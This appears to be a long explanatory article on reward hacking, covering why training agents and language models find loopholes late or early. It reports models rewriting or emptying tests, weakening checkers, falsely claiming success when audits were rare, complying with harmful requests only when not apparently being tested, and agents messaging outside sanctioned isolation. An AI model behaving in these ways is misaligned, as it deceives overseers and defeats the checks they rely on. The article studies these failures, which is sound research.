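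Other work found smooth changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models on a proxy that imitated a larger, "gold" reward model. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by a distance d, the square root of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold reward R, set to zero at the start, followed

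R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At twice that distance, the formula still gives 61% of the peak reward, so the decline is gradual. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which reached their peaks at almost the same distance, and they warn that models capable of actively manipulating the proxy might bring "phase changes" that break the trend. Their smooth curves don't contradict the highway result, because they follow the change within a run and the highway cliff lies between runs.

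Larger networks may sometimes reach the same decline sooner. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one type of language-model judge supplied the reward for policies of four sizes. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but began to decline around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the recorded training. Someone comparing the policies at step 200 might have concluded that only the largest was susceptible. The paper cautions that these curves do not identify a cause or prove that larger policies are inherently harmful.

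*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a "threshold-like" pattern in which language models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters ended training with hacking rates of 8%, 48% and 65%. Three sizes are too few to tell a threshold from a steep slope, especially with such a large gap between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses "phase transition" for a rise in exploits when a task has five linked steps instead of four, which is a change in task length rather than in network size or training time.

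More capable models do not always hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, although none eliminated the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about size from hacking rates across different models, because their training and tasks also differ. More recent work, such as *SimHack* (2026), tries to predict when the exploit will begin within a single run.

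### Detecting a changed policy

If an agent's behaviour can change without warning, one option is to compare it with an agent that people already trust. To test this approach, Pan and colleagues supplied a trusted policy, usually a fairly small network with an acceptable true reward, and other policies that they had labelled acceptable or problematic. A detector had to tell the two groups apart without seeing the true reward.

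Their detectors measured how differently the trusted policy and the other policy chose actions at each step of an episode. One measure, the Hellinger distance, compares the probabilities p and q that the two policies give to each action:

H = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ))

The distance is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no actions in common. If one policy brakes with probability 10% and the other with 30%, and both otherwise keep going, the distance is about 0.18. The detectors then took either the mean distance over the episode or the range, the difference between the largest and smallest distances.

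Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Setting | Mean Jensen–Shannon (a related measure) | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
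| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Outbreak, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% in at least one setting, and both detectors based on means were close to chance in the stopped-car case. Each collection had about two dozen policies at most, so a few policies could change a score considerably. The best detector for each setting gave respectable results, but someone facing an unknown exploit would not know which one to choose.

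Laidlaw and colleagues point out that two policies can take similar actions but have very different results. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the trusted policy looks similar at every step, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. They therefore compared how often each policy reached each situation. In the diabetes setting, penalising differences in these frequencies during training worked better than penalising differences in actions. The best median true reward was −47,600 with the penalty on frequencies and −73,400 with the penalty on actions, while the trusted policy itself scored −72,600.

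Even this comparison cannot always distinguish a harmful departure from a useful one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examined small grid worlds where the researchers knew the safe policy, the hacking policy and the best policy. In many cases, no penalty strength ranked the best policy above both others, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the best policy.

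## Language models that find loopholes during training

Most of the agents described so far began with random networks and had to find every useful action by chance. A language model starts reinforcement learning after it has already learned to predict a large amount of text, including programs, tests for programs and stories about people who cheat on tests. It may therefore be able to describe an exploit before it has tried one. In some experiments language models find loopholes early and reliably, as this knowledge might lead us to expect, but in others they never use a loophole that a programmer would notice at once.

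### Rewards from automatic checks

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is one action of its policy. Developers usually train the model on general text first, then often fine-tune it on example answers, which it learns to imitate, and then apply reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a program can mark the model's attempts, for example by running tests on its code, so nobody has to read them.

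Several of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It does without a value function. Instead, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose that an attempt earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, and that a share p of the attempts pass. Then each pass has an advantage of

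√((1 − p) / p)

If one of eight attempts passes, its reward is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.38 for each passing attempt if seven pass. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The reward depends only on whether an attempt passes the check, so an exploit and an honest solution to the same problem have the same advantage. Training therefore favours exploits most strongly on problems that the model rarely solves honestly. If seven of eight attempts succeed honestly and the other uses an exploit, all eight pass, so the exploit's advantage is zero.

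Prior knowledge of an exploit affects whether a model tries it at all. In a run of 600 training steps with 256 attempts each, a model that tries an exploit once in 100 attempts will probably do so in the first step. A model that would try it only once in a million attempts will probably never try it, since the run has only about 154,000 attempts. Reading about the exploit could raise a model's rate from one in a million to one in 100 without any reward.

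### An arithmetic puzzle with two ways to pass

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such earlier exposure matters. They gave the model a puzzle in which it must combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. The puzzle is in one file and the program that checks the answer is in another, and the model can edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle or weakening the check.

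The reward in training depended on whether the answer passed the check. The researchers separately recorded whether the answer solved the original puzzle, and counted an attempt as hacking if it passed the check without solving the puzzle. This let them measure hacking exactly, which is hard to do in larger programming tasks.

The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six had the same access to the files but got better at the puzzles instead.

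The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on solutions written by o4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally cheated. The researchers followed a common practice and kept every solution that passed the check, so the training data included the successful cheats. These made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

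After fine-tuning, the models still rarely hacked, but several began using the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked when trained directly, ended with a hacking rate of 96%. As hacking became more common, some models stopped producing honest solutions that they could previously find. The hacking rate stayed near zero throughout for Llama3.1-8B and below 20% for two smaller models.

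To test whether the cheats caused the later hacking, rather than some other effect of fine-tuning, Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the examples and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any version they tried. This is strong evidence that the few cheating examples caused the hacking, at least in this model.

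The share of cheats in the fine-tuning data also affected when models began hacking. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three models began hacking later with 5% than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every share, so for this model the share affected only how soon it reached that rate.

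When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were cheats, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19%. This is surprisingly low, since apparently the same model had reached 60% without fine-tuning. Perhaps the 1,900 honest examples made it better at the puzzles, so it had less to gain from cheating. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways.

Earlier examples may also influence which exploit a model uses. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it almost always weakened the check, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, always changed the puzzle instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the examples taught a specific way to cheat as well as a tendency to cheat. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effect of size.

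The tendency carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, an AI judge checked the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solutions that passed the tests the model could see. It labelled 3% of them as cheats before training and 38% afterwards, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of people. The model could not cheat on these tests in the way it had learned on the puzzles, so it wrote code that gave the right answers for the visible tests but would fail on others.

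### Hacking that stops and comes back

Hacking started near zero and rose in the puzzle experiments, but it took a less direct course in Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A submission earned 0.5 points if the code compiled and another 3 points if it passed all the tests. The models could rewrite the tests, but the prompt did not suggest it.

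Both models went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first ten steps, a large fraction of attempts rewrote the tests. Most of them earned little, because the new tests still checked the answer and the model's own code failed them.
2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly left the tests alone and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing them with ones that checked nothing. Hacking then dominated the rest of training.

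The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model. Twenty-five steps is early compared with hide-and-seek, but someone who inspected the models at step 20 would have seen them behaving well and might have concluded that training had stopped their tampering.

Wu and Tang suspected that hacking came back because the models got so little reward for solving problems honestly. They first tested this with easier problems. Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving these honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking.

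Making the problems easier changes more than the reward, so the researchers also ran a test that kept the easier problems and capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each update, at values from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and brought hacking back earlier. The problems, the exploit and the models' starting abilities were the same at every cap, so this is good evidence that the onset of an exploit can depend on how rewarding the alternative is.

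The cap is a better explanation of when hacking returned than of how the models found a version that worked. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what a passing submission looks like. A simpler possibility is that a few attempts happened to remove the checks altogether, and training made such attempts more common because they passed. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

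Either way, the models did not have to discover that they could rewrite the tests. Their policies gave that option a meaningful probability from the first step, but they lacked a version of it that worked. The researchers also expected the option, since they had deliberately given the models access to the tests. The case differs from box surfing in both respects.

Wu and Tang also looked for the concept of a shortcut inside the networks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, with an illegitimate shortcut in only one sentence of each pair. They used the average difference in a network's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence to define a "shortcut" direction, which was almost the same before and after reinforcement learning. When they compared a hacking attempt with a non-hacking attempt, the hacking attempt had the higher shortcut score 97% of the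 time, whereas directions for unrelated qualities such as formality did little better than chance. Training seems to have made the models act on a concept they already had, although this correlation cannot show that the concept caused the hacking.

### Models that miss the loophole

Other researchers have tried to produce hacking and largely failed. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes one such attempt. The group prepared about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own faulty checker, and a secure checker marked the same submissions for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

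The researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' rewards grew one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because many submissions that passed only the faulty checker were honest attempts with bugs that its tests missed. The models hacked much more readily when the prompt asked them to look for exploits, but the researchers considered such prompts too unlike ordinary training.

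In a second experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, both found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Qwen was thus as able as GPT-OSS to find exploits but seldom used them unprompted. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen progressed slowly in reinforcement learning for the same reason.

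This complicates the idea of a represented option. Qwen could produce the exploits when asked, but otherwise its policy gave them very low probability. During training, a model is almost as unlikely to reach such an exploit as one it cannot produce at all.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute varied how models learned about loopholes in programming tasks. They built tasks with three known loopholes and trained two models from each of two families. In one setting, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them. In another, the prompt did not mention the loopholes, but the researchers had previously trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that did. A configuration error led to a third setting that combined the two.

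| Where the model met the loopholes | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | learned to hack | learned to hack |
| Invented documents | learned to hack | did not learn to hack |
| Both | learned to hack | learned to hack |

The documents taught the models about the loopholes, but before reinforcement learning, they mostly did not make the models more likely to use the loopholes unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. So knowledge of an exploit is not enough for a model to discover it in training. The model also has to try it often enough for an attempt to succeed and earn reward.

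We cannot tell from this experiment why the two families differed. The Olmo models had previously been through only general training on text, while OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models further. That extra training may have made them less likely to cheat, or the families may differ in some other way. Hacking was not always permanent. Golechha and colleagues mention a run in which Olmo 32B, with the loopholes described in its prompt, learned to hack and later stopped.

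*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS often hacks on one set of short tasks, even before any training that rewards hacking. It also reports that training a model to have a particular character did not stop it from learning to hack in programming tasks. Whether a model finds a loophole thus depends on the environment as well as the model, so its behavior in one environment is weak evidence of what it will do in another.

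Even models that have learned to hack can miss obvious shortcuts. After reinforcement learning on a varied set of exploitable programming tasks, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B used many different exploits. But in unfamiliar environments, they often tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. In one maze task, the code that calculated the reward was in the available files and was easy to game. The models often did not look for it, but the few times they did, they gamed it successfully. A small penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged them from exploring.

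*Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares two finished models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that share their architecture and their general training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of the benchmark's tasks and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The comparison shows that models with the same general training can differ greatly in how often they use exploits, but it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the later training also differed in other ways.

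Published studies probably make hacking look easier to produce than it is, because researchers have less reason to write up experiments in which no hacking occurred. In some of the experiments that did produce hacking, the models also needed access to the tests, examples of cheating or descriptions of the loophole. But Countdown-Code's first two models hacked without examples, as did Wu and Tang's. Reinforcement learning can therefore make hacking common without deliberate demonstrations, though it often does not.

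### Found by chance or rewarded from the start

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", small training environments with deliberate loopholes. The researchers trained several kinds of language model in each game and recorded how many steps it took for a new exploit to become the model's usual strategy.

In two of the games, the models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more and more. In one of these games, the model had to answer questions and report whether its answers were correct. When these reports were rarely audited, the models learned to claim success whether or not their answers were correct.

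The article gives no figures, but a simple example shows why the frequency of audits matters. Suppose that a claim of success earns 1 point, that auditors check a share q of the claims, and that a false claim costs c points if they catch it. On average, a false claim earns

(1 − q) − qc

and admitting failure earns nothing. False claims therefore pay if q is less than 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 4 points, this means auditing fewer than 20% of the claims. At that point the exploit becomes profitable, but the model still has to make some false claims before training can reinforce them.

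The other game with a chance discovery gave models harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles. The models learned to refuse harmful requests when the style suggested a safety test and to comply with them when it suggested an ordinary user.

Training on text summaries, by contrast, rewarded cheating from the beginning, and cheating naturally became the dominant approach, according to IBM Research. The reward measured how many words and phrases a summary shared with a reference text, and nearly any summary can score a little higher by including a few more of the right words. The model doesn't need a lucky attempt to find this exploit, because each small change toward it raises the reward. We expect this kind of exploit to grow gradually, and the kind that needs a chance discovery to appear after a delay of unpredictable length.

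In the fourth game, models had to submit code to a simulated grading system, and they learned to tamper with the recorded score. The article presents the four games as evidence that models exploit flawed environments even when the reward is correct, but for the summaries, the reward itself measured the wrong thing. The researchers also planted all four loopholes, so the games don't show how often loopholes occur in ordinary training environments.

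### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent

In October 2026, *AgentGarten* returned to hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI that already knew what ramps and walls are for. The researchers left the model's network unchanged and let it improve by taking notes instead of through reinforcement learning.

In each game, one hider arranged the scene, and then one seeker took its turn. Both saw only first-person images, which a neural network generated from the simulated scene, and both acted by writing short programs. After every round of five games, the agent in each role reviewed its own actions and what it had seen, and wrote lessons for the next round in a "playbook". The playbooks were empty at the start.

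By round 4, after at most 20 games, hiders were moving panels to build a shelter. By round 10, after at most 50 games, seekers were carrying a ramp to a wall and climbing over. In one game, the seeker's first leap from the ramp fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. In 2019, shelter building took about 25 million games to appear and ramp use about 100 million.

Later agents learned each lesson from the playbooks instead of discovering it themselves. Agents have also shared findings when nobody had arranged for it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an account by outside evaluators, describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an evaluation in July 2026 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

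*AgentGarten* contrasts 4 rounds with the millions of games in conventional reinforcement learning in its abstract, but cautions against reading this as a ratio of learning speeds. The 2019 agents had to learn from nothing how objects move and what they can do. Astra had read about ramps and shelters, and it may well have read about the 2019 experiment, in which case it already knew several of the winning strategies. But Astra had to interpret images, whereas the 2019 agents received exact positions. The rules also differed, and the newer figures come from a single recorded run and seem to mark a strategy's first appearance rather than its onset.

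The paper reports neither ramp defence nor box surfing. Fifty games may have been too few for either to appear, and because the players take turns, a hider cannot respond while the seeker is moving. Surfing may also be impossible in the new version of the game, since it depended on how OpenAI's agents moved.

Prior knowledge might make surfing harder for a language model to find. Its training text describes people using ramps and building shelters, which points towards these strategies. The text also suggests that surfing is impossible, so an agent that relies on it would be unlikely to try surfing. A randomly initialized network starts without this bias. But the training text also describes glitches in video games, which might lead a language model to try things that would be impossible outside a simulator.

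## Why discoveries come late and then spread fast

A language model that has read about an exploit may try it in its first few training steps, while the hide-and-seek agents needed hundreds of millions of games to start surfing. The table shows what researchers recorded about when such discoveries happened. Most of the cases were covered earlier, but the StarCraft row also draws on *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which tested a training algorithm on the same set of battles and plotted the results.

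| Case | When the option appeared | Evidence for the timing | Runs | Who was surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft brake whose force reading overflowed | Almost immediately | The designer's recollection | — | The designer |
| Box surfing | After about 380 million games | Researchers watched games and tracked box movement | 3 | The designers |
| Trapping the seekers in a game with food | After 35, 70 or 140 billion samples, depending on the rules | Researchers' round figures | — | The designers |
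| Recharging shields in StarCraft II | Some time after the agents had learned to win | Curves of reward and victories | 1 shown | No mention of surprise |
| Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | Between 2 and 10 hours | Test scores from two points in training | 1 of 3 | The researchers, who could not explain the bug |
| Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners | Unknown | None | — | The researchers |
| Cheating on an arithmetic puzzle | Within 100 steps, in several models that had seen examples | Exact count at every step | 2 of 8 models without examples | Nobody: the researchers planted the loophole |
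| Rewriting the tests of programming problems | In the first 10 steps, then again after step 25 | A label on every attempt | 10 of 10 | Nobody: planted |
| Two loopholes in programming problems (*SimHack*) | At a step that varied with the training settings | A label on every attempt | 325 | Nobody: planted |

### What researchers measured and what they only told

The StarCraft curves are the best record of an exploit that nobody had planted, came late and then spread fast. In this battle, the agents control three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which are stronger at close quarters. After a short period of training, the agents won almost every time. Later the average reward rose quickly, while the share of victories fell and became unstable. We would expect this pattern if the agents had begun to hold back so that their enemies' shields could recharge. But *Off-Policy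 Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* plots only one run as an example and offers the shield exploit as the apparent explanation.

Baker and colleagues documented that box surfing appeared late, but not that it appeared abruptly. The Q\*bert bug became common between two measurements taken about eight hours apart. Nobody published timing for the lagoon in CoastRunners, the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack or most of the simulator exploits, so calling them late discoveries is a guess. The sharp changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* are between networks of different sizes, so they do not belong in the table.

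The most precise data on when agents discover a loophole come from experiments where the researchers expected the discovery. Khalifa and colleagues, and Wu and Tang, could label every attempt because they had planted the loopholes and knew what to look for. Researchers who don't know that a loophole exists cannot count how often agents exploit it, so data on real surprises are usually poor.

Even when researchers plant the loophole, the step at which hacking begins depends on how they define it. *SimHack* uses the first step at which at least half of all attempts hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a model counts as hacking once its exploits outnumber its correct answers, or once its correct answers fall below half their original rate. A model that hacks in 30% of its attempts and solves 20% honestly meets the second definition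 but not the first. Because hacking began earlier in some runs than in others, the second paper reports the share of runs that hacked after enough training for the behaviour to settle.

Some exploits spread gradually. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers six ways of gaming a reward that comes from a rubric, a list of marking criteria. It defines onset as the point when there is both a gap between the flawed reward and a clean one and a certain amount of shortcut behaviour. The researchers applied 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common answer as the onset. They also gave the earliest and latest answers as a range, because the shortcuts emerged gradually. Models usually began to exploit a preference for a certain tone or vocabulary early, and began to praise their own answers later.

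### The runs in which nothing happened

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, which they say demonstrate that a tendency towards unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". Showing this would also require a count of the projects that produced no anecdote. We would expect about 30 stories from 1,000 projects that each had a 3% chance of producing a striking exploit, and the same number from 10,000 projects that each had a 0.3% chance.

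The editors mostly left out staged tests of bad behaviour in favour of surprises that came up while researchers were working on something else. This makes the anecdotes more natural, but it doesn't help in estimating how often surprises occur, because researchers had no reason to record that nothing odd happened.

Collections of exploits probably also contain too many late discoveries. Programmers fix an exploit that appears in the first hour as an ordinary bug and forget it, but they are more likely to report one that appears after weeks, in an agent that everyone thought had finished learning. However, collections also leave out late exploits that would have appeared only if training had continued.

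A few papers do describe runs in which no discovery came. Baker and colleagues designed the game in which hiders trap the seekers because they hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food, but that never happened. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their networks often stopped improving for long periods. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of their networks learned to dive to the bottom, shoot left and right, and die when the oxygen ran out. Two of the three final networks trained with the method that found the Q\*bert bug scored about 1,200 or less, no better than the networks from the first two hours. Box surfing came after a long plateau, but a plateau doesn't mean that a discovery will follow.

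Sometimes the discovery comes only in a later project. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated runner that many researchers had used as a test. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues produced an agent that turned cartwheels and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. Many earlier runs had presumably missed the cartwheel, and a collection of surprising results would not include them.

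### Rare sampling

An agent cannot learn from an option before it happens to try it. Suppose that an option has a chance of one in a million, or 10⁻⁶, of occurring in any episode, and that the algorithm collects batches of 10,000 episodes. On average, the option then occurs once in 100 batches. The chance that it has not occurred after n batches is about

e^(−n/100)

After 100 batches, 37% of runs contain no example. One run in ten has an example within the first 11 batches, and one in ten goes more than 230 batches without one. The same discovery can therefore come at very different times in identical training runs, purely by luck.

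The formula also shows that a trick's absence so far is weak evidence that agents won't find it later. If agents have played 100 million games without using a certain trick, its chance per game could still be as high as three in 100 million, at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit assumes the chance stays constant, which it usually doesn't.

Rare sampling could explain why only one of three runs with the same method learned to use the Q\*bert bug. It could also explain why, in the puzzle experiments, models that had seen fewer examples of cheating began to cheat later. Their training made them less likely to try cheating at first, but did not change the reward for it.

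Luck alone explains box surfing less well. The agents played about 270 million games between ramp defence and surfing. An option with a 10⁻⁶ chance per game would have occurred about 270 times, so luck alone could explain the wait only if the chance were closer to one in 270 million. Luck would also have made the three runs differ a great deal. When three runs each wait for one rare event, the quickest takes on average a third of the mean waiting time and the slowest 1.8 times the mean. Baker and colleagues mark the six stages at the same points for all three runs, which would be odd if surfing had begun at such different times. They give no separate figures for each run, so this is only a hint that the wait had a more regular cause.

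### Missing skills

Box surfing takes five steps: bring a box to a ramp, climb onto the box, grab it, ride it to the fort and drop off inside. Suppose that an agent that knows none of these has a 10% chance of getting each one right by accident. The chance of the whole sequence is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵

or once in 100,000 episodes. If two of the steps become habits that the agent performs nearly every time, only three remain to chance. The sequence then has a probability of 10⁻³, or once in 1,000 episodes. The agent has become a hundred times more likely to stumble on the trick, although nothing about the trick has changed and the agent has had no reward for it.

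The timing of a discovery is more predictable than if it depended on luck, because the discovery comes soon after the agent learns the last skill it needs. David Silver describes the training of the Go program AlphaGo in similar terms in an interview reproduced by Dharna and colleagues. He says the program constantly tries new strategies and starts using whatever works, and millions of these "micro discoveries" add up to ideas that are new to people.

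The StarCraft exploit fits this pattern well, because an army can only farm an enemy's shields if it survives long enough for them to recharge. Three Stalkers can survive five Zealots by shooting while the enemy is far off and running away when it comes close. The agents had to learn this to win, and once they could do it reliably, they could also do it without finishing the battle. The hallucinated Oracle similarly required an agent that could stay alive for thousands of turns.

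Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which the wait depended strongly on how difficult the whole sequence was. The hiders could eat food while hidden, but each time they ate a pellet, a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. To eat without interruption, they had to build a fort around the entire square. When the square's sides were one-sixth as long as those of the play area, the hiders learned to do this after about 15 billion samples. At one-fifth, they needed 45 billion. At one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

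Making the square's sides 20% longer tripled the training time. One possible reason is that a larger fort needs more boxes in the right places. If one more box had to be in position and the hiders managed that by accident a third of the time, the wait would triple. But a larger fort also takes longer to build and may have gaps more often, so the hiders may also have had less to gain from it, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

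New skills don't always make a discovery more likely. As a policy improves, it usually becomes less random, so it may try steps it has not yet learned less often. If two of the five surfing steps became certain while the other three fell from 10% to 2%, the probability of the full sequence would be 8 × 10⁻⁶, slightly lower than at the start. The hide-and-seek training included a small bonus for keeping the policy random, which counteracts this loss of randomness, but Baker and colleagues did not measure how much it helped.

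Agents also have to learn to use their skills in the right situation. They could already drag boxes and climb ramps when ramp defence appeared, but surfing took another 270 million games. Seekers had learned to bring ramps to forts, but to surf they had to bring boxes to ramps.

### A changed payoff

Surfing became worthwhile only when the hiders locked the ramps away. Suppose a seeker with a free ramp takes 40 of the 144 scored steps to get into the fort, then keeps a hider in view for the other 104. It finishes with 104 − 40 = 64 points. A seeker that surfs finishes with 24 points, as in the earlier example. While ramps are free, the value function learns to predict about 64 points, so an accidental surf scores 40 points less than predicted, and training makes surfing less likely. With both ramps locked, a seeker outside a good fort can expect −144 points, so the same surf scores 168 points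 more than expected.

The time seekers took to discover surfing should therefore be counted from around 110 million games. Any surfing before then led the seekers to learn something else. Later the hiders learned to lock the boxes as well, so surfing brought a reward less often. Surfing was still possible, because teams of one or two hiders probably often ran out of time to lock every box.

In hide-and-seek, the opponents changed how much reward a strategy earned, but designers can also change this unintentionally. If they patch one exploit, another that earns less reward may become the best one left, as may have happened in StarCraft. Wu and Tang changed the rewards deliberately by limiting how many honest solutions could influence training, which made hacking return sooner.

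In the food game, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. Baker and colleagues write that the behaviour was "completely surprising to us". In the standard version, a hider lost a point whenever it came too close to a wall after the preparation phase. The behaviour emerged in that version after about 70 billion samples, or roughly 350 million games of 200 steps each. The hiders needed half as long without the penalty and twice as long when it applied throughout the game.

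The penalty lowered the reward for working near the walls, and the trap was in a corner. The hiders could still trap seekers, but doing so became harder as well as less rewarding. When the penalty applied throughout, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers, which took an extra skill. So this comparison combines a changed payoff with a missing skill, as box surfing probably did. The payoff alone cannot explain why seekers went without surfing for 270 million games after it had become worthwhile.

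### Amplification

When an agent tries an option and gets more reward than expected, training makes the agent choose that option more often. The next batch then contains more examples of the option, so training makes it more common still.

To see how this growth looks over time, let p be the probability of the exploit, and let the policy choose between the exploit and everything else. A neural network usually stores such a choice as a preference z, which can be any number, and converts it to a probability:

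p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This means that z is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. If each update raises z by the same amount k, then

dp/dt = k p(1 − p)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes how a rumour or an infection spreads. The exploit spreads slowly at first because few episodes contain it, and slows again at the end because few episodes remain without it.

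Since z rises in a straight line, the number of updates between two probabilities is the difference in z divided by k. At a probability of 10⁻⁶, z is −13.8. At 1%, it is −4.6, and at one half, it is 0. Going from 10⁻⁶ to one half therefore takes 13.8/k updates, and two thirds of them (9.2/k) pass before the exploit reaches 1%. With k = 0.1, someone who watched a few dozen episodes now and then would probably notice nothing for the first 92 updates, and 46 updates later the exploit would appear in half of all episodes, even though its odds grew at the same rate throughout.

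The assumption that every update raises z by the same amount is generous. In the plain policy gradient, the average change in z is itself proportional to p(1 − p), because an option that rarely occurs contributes little to the average. If the exploit earns D more than the alternative and the step size is α, the equation becomes

dp/dt = αD p²(1 − p)²

When an exploit is rare, its small probability p now slows learning in two ways. The agent seldom tries the exploit, and each change in its preference for the exploit barely changes p. The table compares the two rules with k and αD both set to 0.1.

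| Probability of the exploit | Updates needed with constant k | Updates needed with the plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46 | 9,900,000 |
| 1% | 92 | 9,999,000 |
| 50% | 138 | 10,000,000 |

With the plain gradient, the exploit's probability stays below 1% for 99.99% of the time, then rises to one half in only about 1,100 updates. On a chart of the whole run, that rise would look like a vertical line. But the equation describes an average over many possible batches, and actual training is less smooth. Most batches contain no examples of a rare exploit, and a single lucky batch can raise its probability a lot.

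Practical algorithms also change how fast a behavior spreads. The version of Proximal Policy Optimization used for hide-and-seek stops encouraging an action once its probability has risen by 20% since the agents collected the data. At 20% per round, a single action needs 72 rounds to get from 10⁻⁶ to one half, and it spends 51 of them below 1%. An action's probability can sometimes rise faster than this, and a sequence of several actions can grow faster than any one of them. But even at 20% per round, with roughly 3,300 two-against-two games in each round, 72 rounds take only about 240,000 games, less than a thousandth of the wait for surfing. Either surfing spread much more slowly than the algorithm allowed, or most of the wait came before it began to spread.

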